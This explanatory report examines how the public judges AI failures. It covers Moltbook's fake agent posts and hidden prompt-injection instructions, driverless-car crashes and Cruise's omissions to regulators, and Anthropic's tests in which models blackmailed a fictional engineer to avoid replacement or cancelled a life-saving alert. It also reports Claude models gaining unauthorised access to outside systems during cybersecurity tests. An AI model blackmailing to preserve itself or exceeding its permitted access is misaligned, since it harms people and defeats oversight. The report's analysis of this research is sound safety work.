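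The cloud security company Wiz examined Moltbook's software and found about 17,000 human accounts behind the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, with no limit on how many agents one account could add (Euronews, 2026). Moltbook had also left its database open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's researchers confirmed that outsiders could change live posts (Fortune, 2026). In NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?*, Wiz researcher Nagli describes an easier route, in which anyone with a key to the site's programming interface could post directly and the text would look like an agent's.

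These findings showed that people could pose as agents, but not how often they did. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to estimate this from the timing of posts, which tend to be evenly spaced when software wakes an agent on a schedule and irregular when a person steps in. The paper also used an outage in which Moltbook reset the agents' login credentials. An unattended agent stayed silent until its owner noticed and logged it in again, while a person actively steering an account could bring it back sooner.

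The study traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them. Four showed irregular timing or a sharp decline after the restart, both signs of human involvement. The site's design had encouraged a fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed. So the study could not clearly attribute any of the six to agents acting alone. The dramatic material, such as claims of consciousness and manifestos against humanity, came overwhelmingly from accounts with strong signs of human prompting.

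Timing is indirect evidence, though, because an owner can tell an agent to write about machine consciousness and then leave it to post on schedule. Stewart described to Fortune (2026) this middle category, in which an AI wrote the text but a person chose the topic.

Much of the ordinary traffic does look automated. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) counted 6,384 posts from a single account in 15 days, or about 426 a day, but did not verify that all the accounts were non-human. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several agents and that people may imitate them.

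Even posts that agents wrote unaided would be weak evidence of a conspiracy. Kahn points out that the models on Moltbook were already trained and did not learn from what happened there. They had learned to write from human text, including science fiction and Reddit threads in which people ask to talk privately. Batra, the researcher from the Facebook project, added that this text no doubt included news coverage of his chatbots. Facebook's programs had drifted from English because doing so helped them bargain, but a Moltbook agent that proposed a secret language may simply have been imitating bots in stories.

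Kahn also reports dangers unrelated to the agents' supposed plans. The open database exposed 35,000 email addresses as well as the agents' keys. One analysis found that 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions meant to make any agent that read them act against its owner. Many of these agents could use software tools on their owners' computers. An owner deciding whether to let an agent join had more reason to worry about those posts than about AI agents rebelling.

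### Questions for the first day

Checking the original records would have cleared up much of this immediately. Facebook's paper, which described the language problem and its solution, had been public for weeks. Roose's transcript was online. The only source for the drone story was a summary of a speech. A reader who searched Moltbook for the three viral posts would have found that one was missing.

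A reader can also ask what people had told the system to do, or rewarded it for doing. Facebook's programs broke no rule when they abandoned English, because the researchers had not yet rewarded them for keeping to it. Bing's chatbot did cross limits that Microsoft had set, with some prompting from Roose. On Moltbook, readers mostly could not see the owners' instructions, so they had reason not to treat any post as an agent's own idea.

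Reporters could also call the organisation concerned before publishing. The Air Force denied the drone story within about a day. This check works less well when the story is true and embarrassing, because the organisation may deny it anyway. So when a story damages an organisation, its confirmation is stronger evidence than its denial. Microsoft's decision to restrict its own new product, for example, was better evidence of a problem than any reassurance would have been that the product was working well.

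Asking questions would not have established within a day who wrote what on Moltbook. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, told *The Verge* that authorship was "close to impossible to measure", because the site receives a finished text and has no means of identifying what produced it. It was sensible at first to withhold judgement about the agents and be wary of the site.

The four stories should have affected someone with calibrated trust in quite different ways. Bing's behaviour was a reason to trust that chatbot less, particularly in long conversations. The drone story was no reason to change one's view of any existing weapon. Facebook's experiment showed that a badly specified reward can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but also that the researchers noticed the problem and fixed it. Moltbook's open database was a reason to doubt the competence of the people who ran the site.

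### Whether corrections undo a first impression

Psychologists have studied what happens when people believe a report and then learn that it was wrong. In a typical experiment, participants read 10 to 15 statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and a later one retracts this. Participants then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* summarises the usual result: people who read the correction rely on the false cause less than people who saw no correction, but often more than people who never heard of that cause.

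Psychologists call this the continued-influence effect. Forgetting does not fully explain it. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that misinformation can keep affecting people's reasoning even when they demonstrably remember the correction, and even when researchers have warned them about the effect in advance.

The effect extends to attitudes, which are closer to trust than beliefs about a fire are. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* reports that people who read a false claim and its correction typically do not return to the attitudes of a control group that saw neither. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* compared positive and negative claims. In its first study, corrections removed the persuasive effect of the positive claims but left some of the effect of the negative ones.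 The corrections worked equally well on both, but the negative claims had moved people further to begin with.

By that reasoning, a false report of a killer drone might leave some distrust even among people who read the retraction. But these experiments did not use stories about AI, and researchers showed participants the correction soon after the claim, whereas many people outside the laboratory never see one.

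Rewording a correction is unlikely to help much (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021, *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*). The number of people it reaches may matter more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false story lowers its readers' trust in AI by nine points on a 100-point scale, and a third of them later see a correction that restores two-thirds of the trust they lost. Average trust among all the readers is then still seven points down. A perfect correction seen by the same third would leave it six points down, while the imperfect one would leave it three points down if every reader saw it.

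The fact-checks of the four stories did not count how many people saw each claim or its correction, so evidence of their reach is only indirect. The clearest evidence is that the story about Facebook's chatbots resurfaced. Four years after Batra's rebuttal, Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) debunked it again because social media posts were presenting the experiment as recent. Some of the people who saw those posts were probably hearing of the experiment for the first time, without the corrections from 2017.

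## Driverless cars, where crashes can be set against miles driven

Some information about how often driverless cars go wrong is public, while few reporters who cover chatbots can find out how many conversations went well for each one that went wrong. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of the automated vehicles they operate. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs robotaxis (taxis without drivers) in several American cities. It publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel, so outsiders can calculate how often they crash per mile. The two crashes that most alarmed the public, however, involved other companies.

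### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber had the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever its own system was driving. The NTSB named the probable cause as the inattention of the employee,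 who was looking at a phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its test drivers as contributing factors.

These faults in one company's software and management revealed little about other companies' cars. But people who didn't know how the cars differed could still take the death as evidence about all driverless cars. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) say that the death and a later crash involving the company Cruise were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes, although both crashes may be atypical for such cars.

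### What Cruise did not tell the regulator

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes what happened. A car with a human driver had hit the woman in a crosswalk and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

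The next day Cruise met officials from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. According to the order, the video that officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, but not its permit for testing with a safety driver.

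The department gave two grounds for its order. It said that the cars were unsafe, since one had moved with a person beneath it, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which made it harder for the department to judge the cars. In Mayer and colleagues' terms for trust, the first is a doubt about ability and the second a doubt about integrity. Hull and Welch (2023) reported the decision for Bloomberg in *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state*. The rest of the headline mentioned a series of accidents but not the missing footage.

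Cruise disputed the second ground. According to The Robot Report, the company said it had shown the DMV the complete video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly or in full. By this account, Cruise may not have edited the video, but its employees did not mention the dragging, the most important fact, and left regulators to notice it in the video themselves.

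The DMV might have suspended Cruise even if the company had described the dragging at the first meeting. The dragging alone was a serious failure, and the department did not say how much weight it gave to each reason for the suspension. But a regulator that relies on a company for video and data has reason to treat an omission as a safety problem in itself, because it can no longer assume that the company's other reports are complete. NHTSA also penalised Cruise in 2024 for failing to report the crash fully. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of that year.

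### Fear of self-driving cars

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported the first result, three in four, and Fortune (2017) reported 78% for the following year. The figure had dropped to 63% by December 2017. It rose to 73% in spring 2018, after the Tempe crash.

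A rise of ten points is too large to be sampling error. If each survey questioned about 1,000 drivers, as AAA's more recent ones have, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than four points. AAA attributed the rise to the crashes, and the timing supports that explanation. But *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* (Hawkins) refers to several high-profile crashes, two of them fatal, so the Uber death was not the only possible cause. The surveys also had no comparison group of drivers who had not heard the news. And the figure had fallen by 15 points in 2017 without any crash to explain it, which suggests that answers can shift a good deal for other reasons.

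The increase lasted at least a year. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* gives 71% for the next annual survey. Later results match the timing of the crashes less closely. AAA's figure rose from 55% in early 2022 to 68% in early 2023, several months before the Cruise crash. It was 66% in early 2024, three months after California suspended Cruise, so the survey did not detect a nationwide rise in fear after that episode.

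By January 2025 the share had fallen to 61%, according to F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, reports that 13% would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier. About a quarter chose neither answer. The later surveys offered an "unsure" option, so their figures are not strictly comparable with those from 2018.

The crashes of early 2018 probably account for much of that year's rise in fear, but not for its overall level, because three-quarters of drivers were already afraid in 2016, before any driverless car had killed a pedestrian.

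### Blame for the same crash

A few crashes may matter so much partly because people judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same accident. Psychologists test this by giving participants a short description of a crash and changing only who or what was driving.

In *Machines versus humans* (2019), Liu, Du and Xu ran five such experiments with 1,267 participants. People tended to rate a crash as more severe if it involved a self-driving car, whether the crash injured or killed someone, and even if the self-driving car had not caused it. The researchers traced this to people's existing negative feelings about self-driving cars. De Freitas and colleagues found a similar pattern for legal liability in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025). Their participants read about crashes in which the self-driving car was not at fault, but still held its maker more liable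 than they held a human driver, or the maker of an ordinary car, in the same position. The self-driving car's presence led them to imagine how it might have avoided the crash.

The result changes when a person and a machine share the driving. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described to participants cases in which shared-control cars had killed a pedestrian. If only one driver had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues feared that the public would underreact to faulty software in these cars.

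In the Tempe case, too, both the software and the employee had failed. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber and charged the employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case illustrates the finding but does not test it, because the outcome depended on the law as well as on people's intuitions.

Companies can also compare their cars with human drivers. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Federal investigators later confirmed the approach speed of 17 mph. But the 14 mph estimate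 depends on Waymo's model and assumes that the human driver would not have slowed down earlier on seeing children near a school.

### Crashes per million miles

Comparing single crashes in this way doesn't show how often crashes happen. The newest independent estimate is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They released it in July 2026, after submitting it to a journal but before peer review was complete.

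The researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Many covered the same event, and merging them left 977 incidents. They then removed about a quarter, for example because a person had been driving, the car was in a private garage, or a parking gate arm had come down on a car. That left 736 with usable descriptions.

Most of these were still too minor to compare with human crashes. Human drivers leave about half their crashes unreported, but until 2025 companies had to report even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no driver.

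Waymo's cars had driven 49.957 million miles in that mode, so their 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 901,500 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but this reflects only two crashes.

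The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers counted. Counting all 372 that Waymo reported for its driverless cars would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, well above the human figure, but it would compare every scrape by a robotaxi with only those human crashes that reached the police. The researchers excluded 308 of the Waymo crashes as too minor. For the two rates to be equal, 139 of those, or 45%, would have to have been wrongly excluded. Errors on that scale seem unlikely, though a smaller number could narrow the gap.

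Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now covers over 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives the underlying injury rates per kilometre, which convert to about 0.7 per million miles for Waymo and 3.8 for human drivers. Both rates are more than twice those that Teoh and colleagues found. The human rate is higher partly because Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. The percentage reductions in the two comparisons are still nearly identical, which is some reassurance that the advantage does not come from one method of counting.

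Earlier comparisons also found fewer crashes. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), covered 7.1 million Waymo miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Waymo produced that study, so the IIHS estimate is valuable mainly because someone other than Waymo did the analysis.

### What critics say of the comparison

Driverless cars have still not driven enough miles to show whether they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of driverless cars in the federal reports for their period. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would be expected to include 1.1 fatal crashes, with about a 33% chance of none. Even a fleet with twice the human rate would have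 an 11% chance of none over that distance. It would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that the cars had a lower rate than human drivers. Waymo has now driven further than that, but its published figure combines deaths with serious injuries.

Other objections concern where the cars drive. The IIHS comparison leaves out freeways for both groups because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study, but the remaining roads still differ. Of Waymo's crashes, 48% happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that lower speeds generally make crashes less severe. The researchers could not correct for this because nobody has published mileage by speed limit. The areas do not match exactly either, since Waymo's cars drove mainly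 in San Francisco itself, while the human figures for that region include Oakland and other surrounding places.

Critics also question which human drivers make a fair benchmark. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog USA (2026) calls it far too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it does not make a car "safe", but they defend it as a measure of how people really drive. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the related complaint that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average American car mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, published by Waymo, found that Waymo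 had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest models. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the gap, at least in that study.

Driverless cars have fewer injuries partly because many of them are empty. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the crashes that IIHS counted had nobody inside. In Jang's study of the more serious crashes of driverless cars from all companies, 28% involved an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity. This hardly matters to pedestrians, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi has reason to discount the injury figures somewhat.

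All these estimates rely on what companies disclose. Waymo volunteers its mileage, while its competitors publish little or none. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported, but without Cruise's mileage they could not tell whether its cars crashed more often than Waymo's or than human drivers. Companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these correctly. Jang attributes this to how operators describe the crashes. The IIHS researchers read the descriptions themselves. People may be harder to mislead than the model was, but the researchers still relied on the same kind of text.

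Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, told Smart Cities Dive that the IIHS findings show why people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". But Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a company's overall safety statistics can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures and minor incidents, according to Infobae. Waymo's behaviour around school buses partly supports both views.

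### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 a television station in Atlanta broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles and were adding two million a week.

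The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars around school buses between the start of the school year and late November. In one, a pupil was still in the road. Waymo said that it had identified a software problem and updated its cars by 17 November. Its safety chief told KSAT that the cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). By 1 December the district had recorded another violation. Waymo issued a formal recall that month, in the form of a software update. By late January the count in Austin was 23, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine.

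CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo refused a school district's request to stop operating near its schools while pupils were getting on and off buses. When CBS asked about the federal investigation, Waymo cited its low rate of injury crashes. That rate is good evidence that the cars seldom hurt people, but it does not show whether they obey a particular law. A car that passes a stopped school bus crosses one of the clearest limits it can have, but if it hits no one, the crash figures do not include it.

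A remote assistant's mistake caused one violation after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which describes the NTSB's preliminary findings, also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Other road users therefore break this rule too, but one incident is too little to estimate how often.

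In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, although that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The company has also said that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. Anyone could check Waymo's claim that its cars are better than human drivers at stopping for buses if the company published the exact number and a comparable figure existed for humans.

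## The Claude blackmail test and how it was reported

Outsiders can compare Waymo cars' crashes with their mileage, but they have no such figure for AI agents doing office work. Much of what they know about agents comes from tests that developers run before releasing a model. In May 2025 Anthropic, an American AI company, released a model called Claude Opus 4 with a system card of about 120 pages. One page described a test in which the model blackmailed an engineer over an affair. Anthropic had invented the engineer, the affair and the company where both worked. News outlets reported the result within a day, some making it much clearer than others that it came from a test.

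### What the testers set up

Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at the fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. In the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work), Anthropic told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In many runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

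The model resorted to blackmail more often when the emails implied that its replacement did not share its values. The 84% figure in the system card comes from runs in which the emails described the replacement as more capable but sharing the model's values. Earlier Claude models also resorted to blackmail in this scenario, though less often.

Right after the 84% figure, the system card explains that Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only resort to blackmail or accept its replacement. When it had other options, the model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to key decision-makers.

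Anthropic wrote that such behaviour was difficult to elicit, that the model did it openly, and that it did not seem to affect more ordinary work. The company did not think its concerns about the model amounted to "a major new risk", but accepted that a more capable model with more powerful tools could be somewhat more dangerous.

Blackmail can be difficult to elicit and still occur in 84% of runs, because every run used a scenario built to produce it. Estimating how often it would occur in real use also requires knowing how often real work puts a model in a similar position. If that happened in one session in ten million (an invented number), and the model then behaved as it did in the test, blackmail would occur about once in 12 million sessions. The test measured only the 84% rate, and even that might not carry over to a real office, where the model would have other options.

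### The follow-up with 16 models

In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*. Nolan (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that the study covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

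The follow-up that produced the 96% figure for Claude Opus 4 used a different set-up from the system card's, so the figure doesn't mean that the model had got worse. The new set-up replaced the engineer with an executive, and it combined the threat of replacement with a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's plans. According to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, the researchers counted a run as harmful only if it met two conditions, one of which was an automatic check that the model had sent its threat to the right address. A run in which the model only considered blackmail in its written reasoning did not count.

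A more extreme scenario let the models cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. Most of the models cancelled it when they faced both replacement and a conflict of goals. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived" and less likely to arise in reality than the blackmail scenario.

Anthropic cautioned that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real work usually offers other options, such as raising the problem with a user. But because models from different companies behaved alike, it thought the behaviour reflected a fundamental risk of AI agents rather than a quirk of one developer's methods. It also noted that companies give agents goals and access to a lot of information on their users' computers. An assistant with access to a mailbox, like the one in this report's earlier example, could easily come across a secret.

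### How news outlets told it

Semafor's headline, *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), made clear that the event was a test, and the article's second paragraph described the company and the emails as fictional. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, left out the test, but the article mentioned it in the first sentence. About halfway down, the article explained the fictional company, the choice between two options and the model's preference for ethical means.

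The headline of Fortune's first story, Nolan's *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (2025), read like news of a real threat to a real person. The summary beneath it mentioned a "fictional test", and the third paragraph gave the two options. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* also presented the test as a real event, though the article described simulated threats.

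Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) opened by saying the model was attracting attention for its ability to "scheme, deceive and attempt to blackmail humans when faced with shutdown". Further down, it mentioned testing and fictional emails, and noted that the model had started with less drastic efforts. It did not mention that the scenario had left the model only two options.

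Five weeks later, some of the context had disappeared. Dawn's *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (2025), an AFP news agency story in a Pakistani newspaper, said near the top that Claude 4 had "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer", without indicating in that sentence that the engineer was fictional. Fortune published the same AFP story with the same opening, Urbain's *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (2025), but under a longer headline that ended "during stress-testing scenarios".

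These articles are too few to show how most of the press behaved, but they do show two separate omissions. Readers may believe that somebody received a threat if an article doesn't say the blackmail happened in a test. If it mentions the test but not that the model's choices were restricted, they may still think the model passed over harmless alternatives. The second omission is easier to overlook, and it matters more to someone deciding whether to give an assistant access to their email.

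Aengus Lynch, a researcher on the follow-up study, also shortened the story, as reporters had. The BBC quoted a post in which he wrote that "we see blackmail across all frontier models", whatever goals the models had. The quoted words did not mention the test scenario.

### The claim in a speech and in policy debate

In 2025 Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, discussed the research at the Sydney Dialogue, a technology and security conference. When asked whether the model had been ready to kill someone, she said yes. On 11 February 2026 an X user posted a clip of the exchange as breaking news, although the post did mention testing.

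NDTV's *This AI Model "Was Ready To Kill Someone"* then called the clip a "startling new revelation", eight months after Anthropic had published the study. It reported that Claude had planned to murder an engineer who wanted to shut it down. This seems to merge two scenarios. The engineer came from the blackmail test in the system card, while the follow-up involved the death of an executive whose emergency alert the models could cancel. The article did explain further down that the emails were fictional and that Anthropic had been stress-testing its models.

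McGregor's one-word answer was good evidence that Anthropic had obtained the result, but it was too short to convey that her company considered the scenario extremely contrived.

The research had reached legal and policy readers much earlier. In July 2025 the law and national security site Lawfare published *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, an essay by the law scholar Peter Salib. Salib (2025) used the study to argue that rogue AI was no longer a worry only for science fiction or the distant future. The title stated the most alarming result, but the line beneath it began "In recent simulations".

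### The argument over realism

Some of the most detailed criticism came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that itself tests AI models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had noted impressive signs, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing Nim.

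Summerfield and colleagues see a similar risk in the blackmail test. The scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model, so the model may have been following cues in the story. They accept that the test shows a model can produce blackmail. But they think it shows little about propensity, a system's tendency to do something unprompted, because nobody knows whether the model would have done the same in a less contrived situation.

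They propose keeping the structure of such tests while changing the story. For example, researchers could instruct a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavered between the two, nobody would call that a threat to humanity. Several alarming results, such as a model's failure to obey a shutdown command that conflicts with its main task, may have the same structure. If models waver equally often in both cases, the shutdown result is alarming mainly because of the story around it.

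Summerfield and colleagues also object to anecdotes, which tend to lose their context as people repeat them. Their example is a well-known story from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. The model hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who retell the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

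Summerfield and colleagues' last objection is to the language of the follow-up study, which described models as willing to take harmful actions intentionally in pursuit of their goals. They reply that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly does not reveal a wish to break anyone's legs. The technology journalist Benj Edwards made the point more bluntly in his Ars Technica article *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* (2025), which described the results as "design flaws dressed up as intentional guile".

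Defenders answer that these tests exist to find failures before they do harm, so the scenario need not be typical. If a developer hopes that its model will never blackmail anyone, one clear case shows that training has not prevented it, even if the set-up is artificial. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's safety work, told Axios that such behaviour justified thorough testing, because as models become more capable they gain the abilities they would need to deceive people. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told CBS News that more autonomy for AI systems gives people more reason to worry about whether the systems do what people want.

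Defenders also reject the charge that the researchers hid the artificial set-up. Summerfield and colleagues wrote that the researchers "admit" the study's constraints in supplementary material, but Anthropic's system card had stated the most important one in its main text. Defenders respond to the actor argument by pointing out that users deal with the character a model plays. If that character sends someone a threatening email, it doesn't help the recipient to know that the software had no real wish to harm anyone.

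Neither study shows how often a deployed agent would blackmail anyone, which supports the critics on frequency, but the defenders are more convincing on whether the test was worth running. The studies show that such behaviour can occur, and Anthropic sometimes claimed more than that. It wrote that the models had "calculated" harmful behaviour "as the optimal path", which is a claim about why they acted. The models' written reasoning is weak evidence for this claim, because Anthropic warns in its own system card that such reasoning often omits things that influenced the model.

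Researchers also choose whose rules a test checks. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's study tested whether agents would turn against people defending a company's legitimate interests. The paper instead tests agents in situations where the company's interests conflict with the law, and reports a gap in their training. An agent that covers up its employer's fraud may stay within its operator's limits while breaking the law, and the blackmail test could not detect this.

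### What later models scored

Anthropic says it has since removed the behaviour that the test exposed. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain what they think went wrong. Almost all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools such as email. In the blackmail scenario, the model therefore relied on patterns learned from human-written text, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continuing it as an AI character in science fiction might. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training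 had tied good conduct partly to the Claude character.

The team first tried training the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. Across three tests, including blackmail, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the training examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values. The team got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice.

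These findings partly support both sides of the dispute. The dramatic-story explanation is close to the critics' comparison with an actor. But the test exposed a real gap in safety training that affected the kind of agent companies were starting to sell. Without the test, Anthropic might not have found the gap until later. The Next Web (2026) argued that learning an AI was only playing an evil AI is little comfort, since the harm to a victim would be the same.

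A perfect score on the blackmail test is limited evidence that a model is trustworthy. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on such scenarios can reduce misbehaviour in the test without reducing it in general, which also makes the remaining problems harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from those it had trained on, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models.

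Publicity creates a further problem, because a model that recognises a famous test may behave well in it without being any safer in an unfamiliar situation. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail study, so those models could not have been trained on accounts of it. Later models may have been.

The good results also received some clear coverage. NDTV's *Why Did Claude AI Try To Blackmail An Executive?*, published after Anthropic explained its fix in May 2026, said in its first sentence that the executive was fictional and the attempt took place in an internal safety test. But it presented the year-old blackmail result as something Anthropic had just revealed.

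### Evidence from real systems

By the summer of 2026, the argument drew on real incidents as well as tests set in fictional companies. In July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed records of its own cybersecurity tests. It disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had reached the internet during these tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

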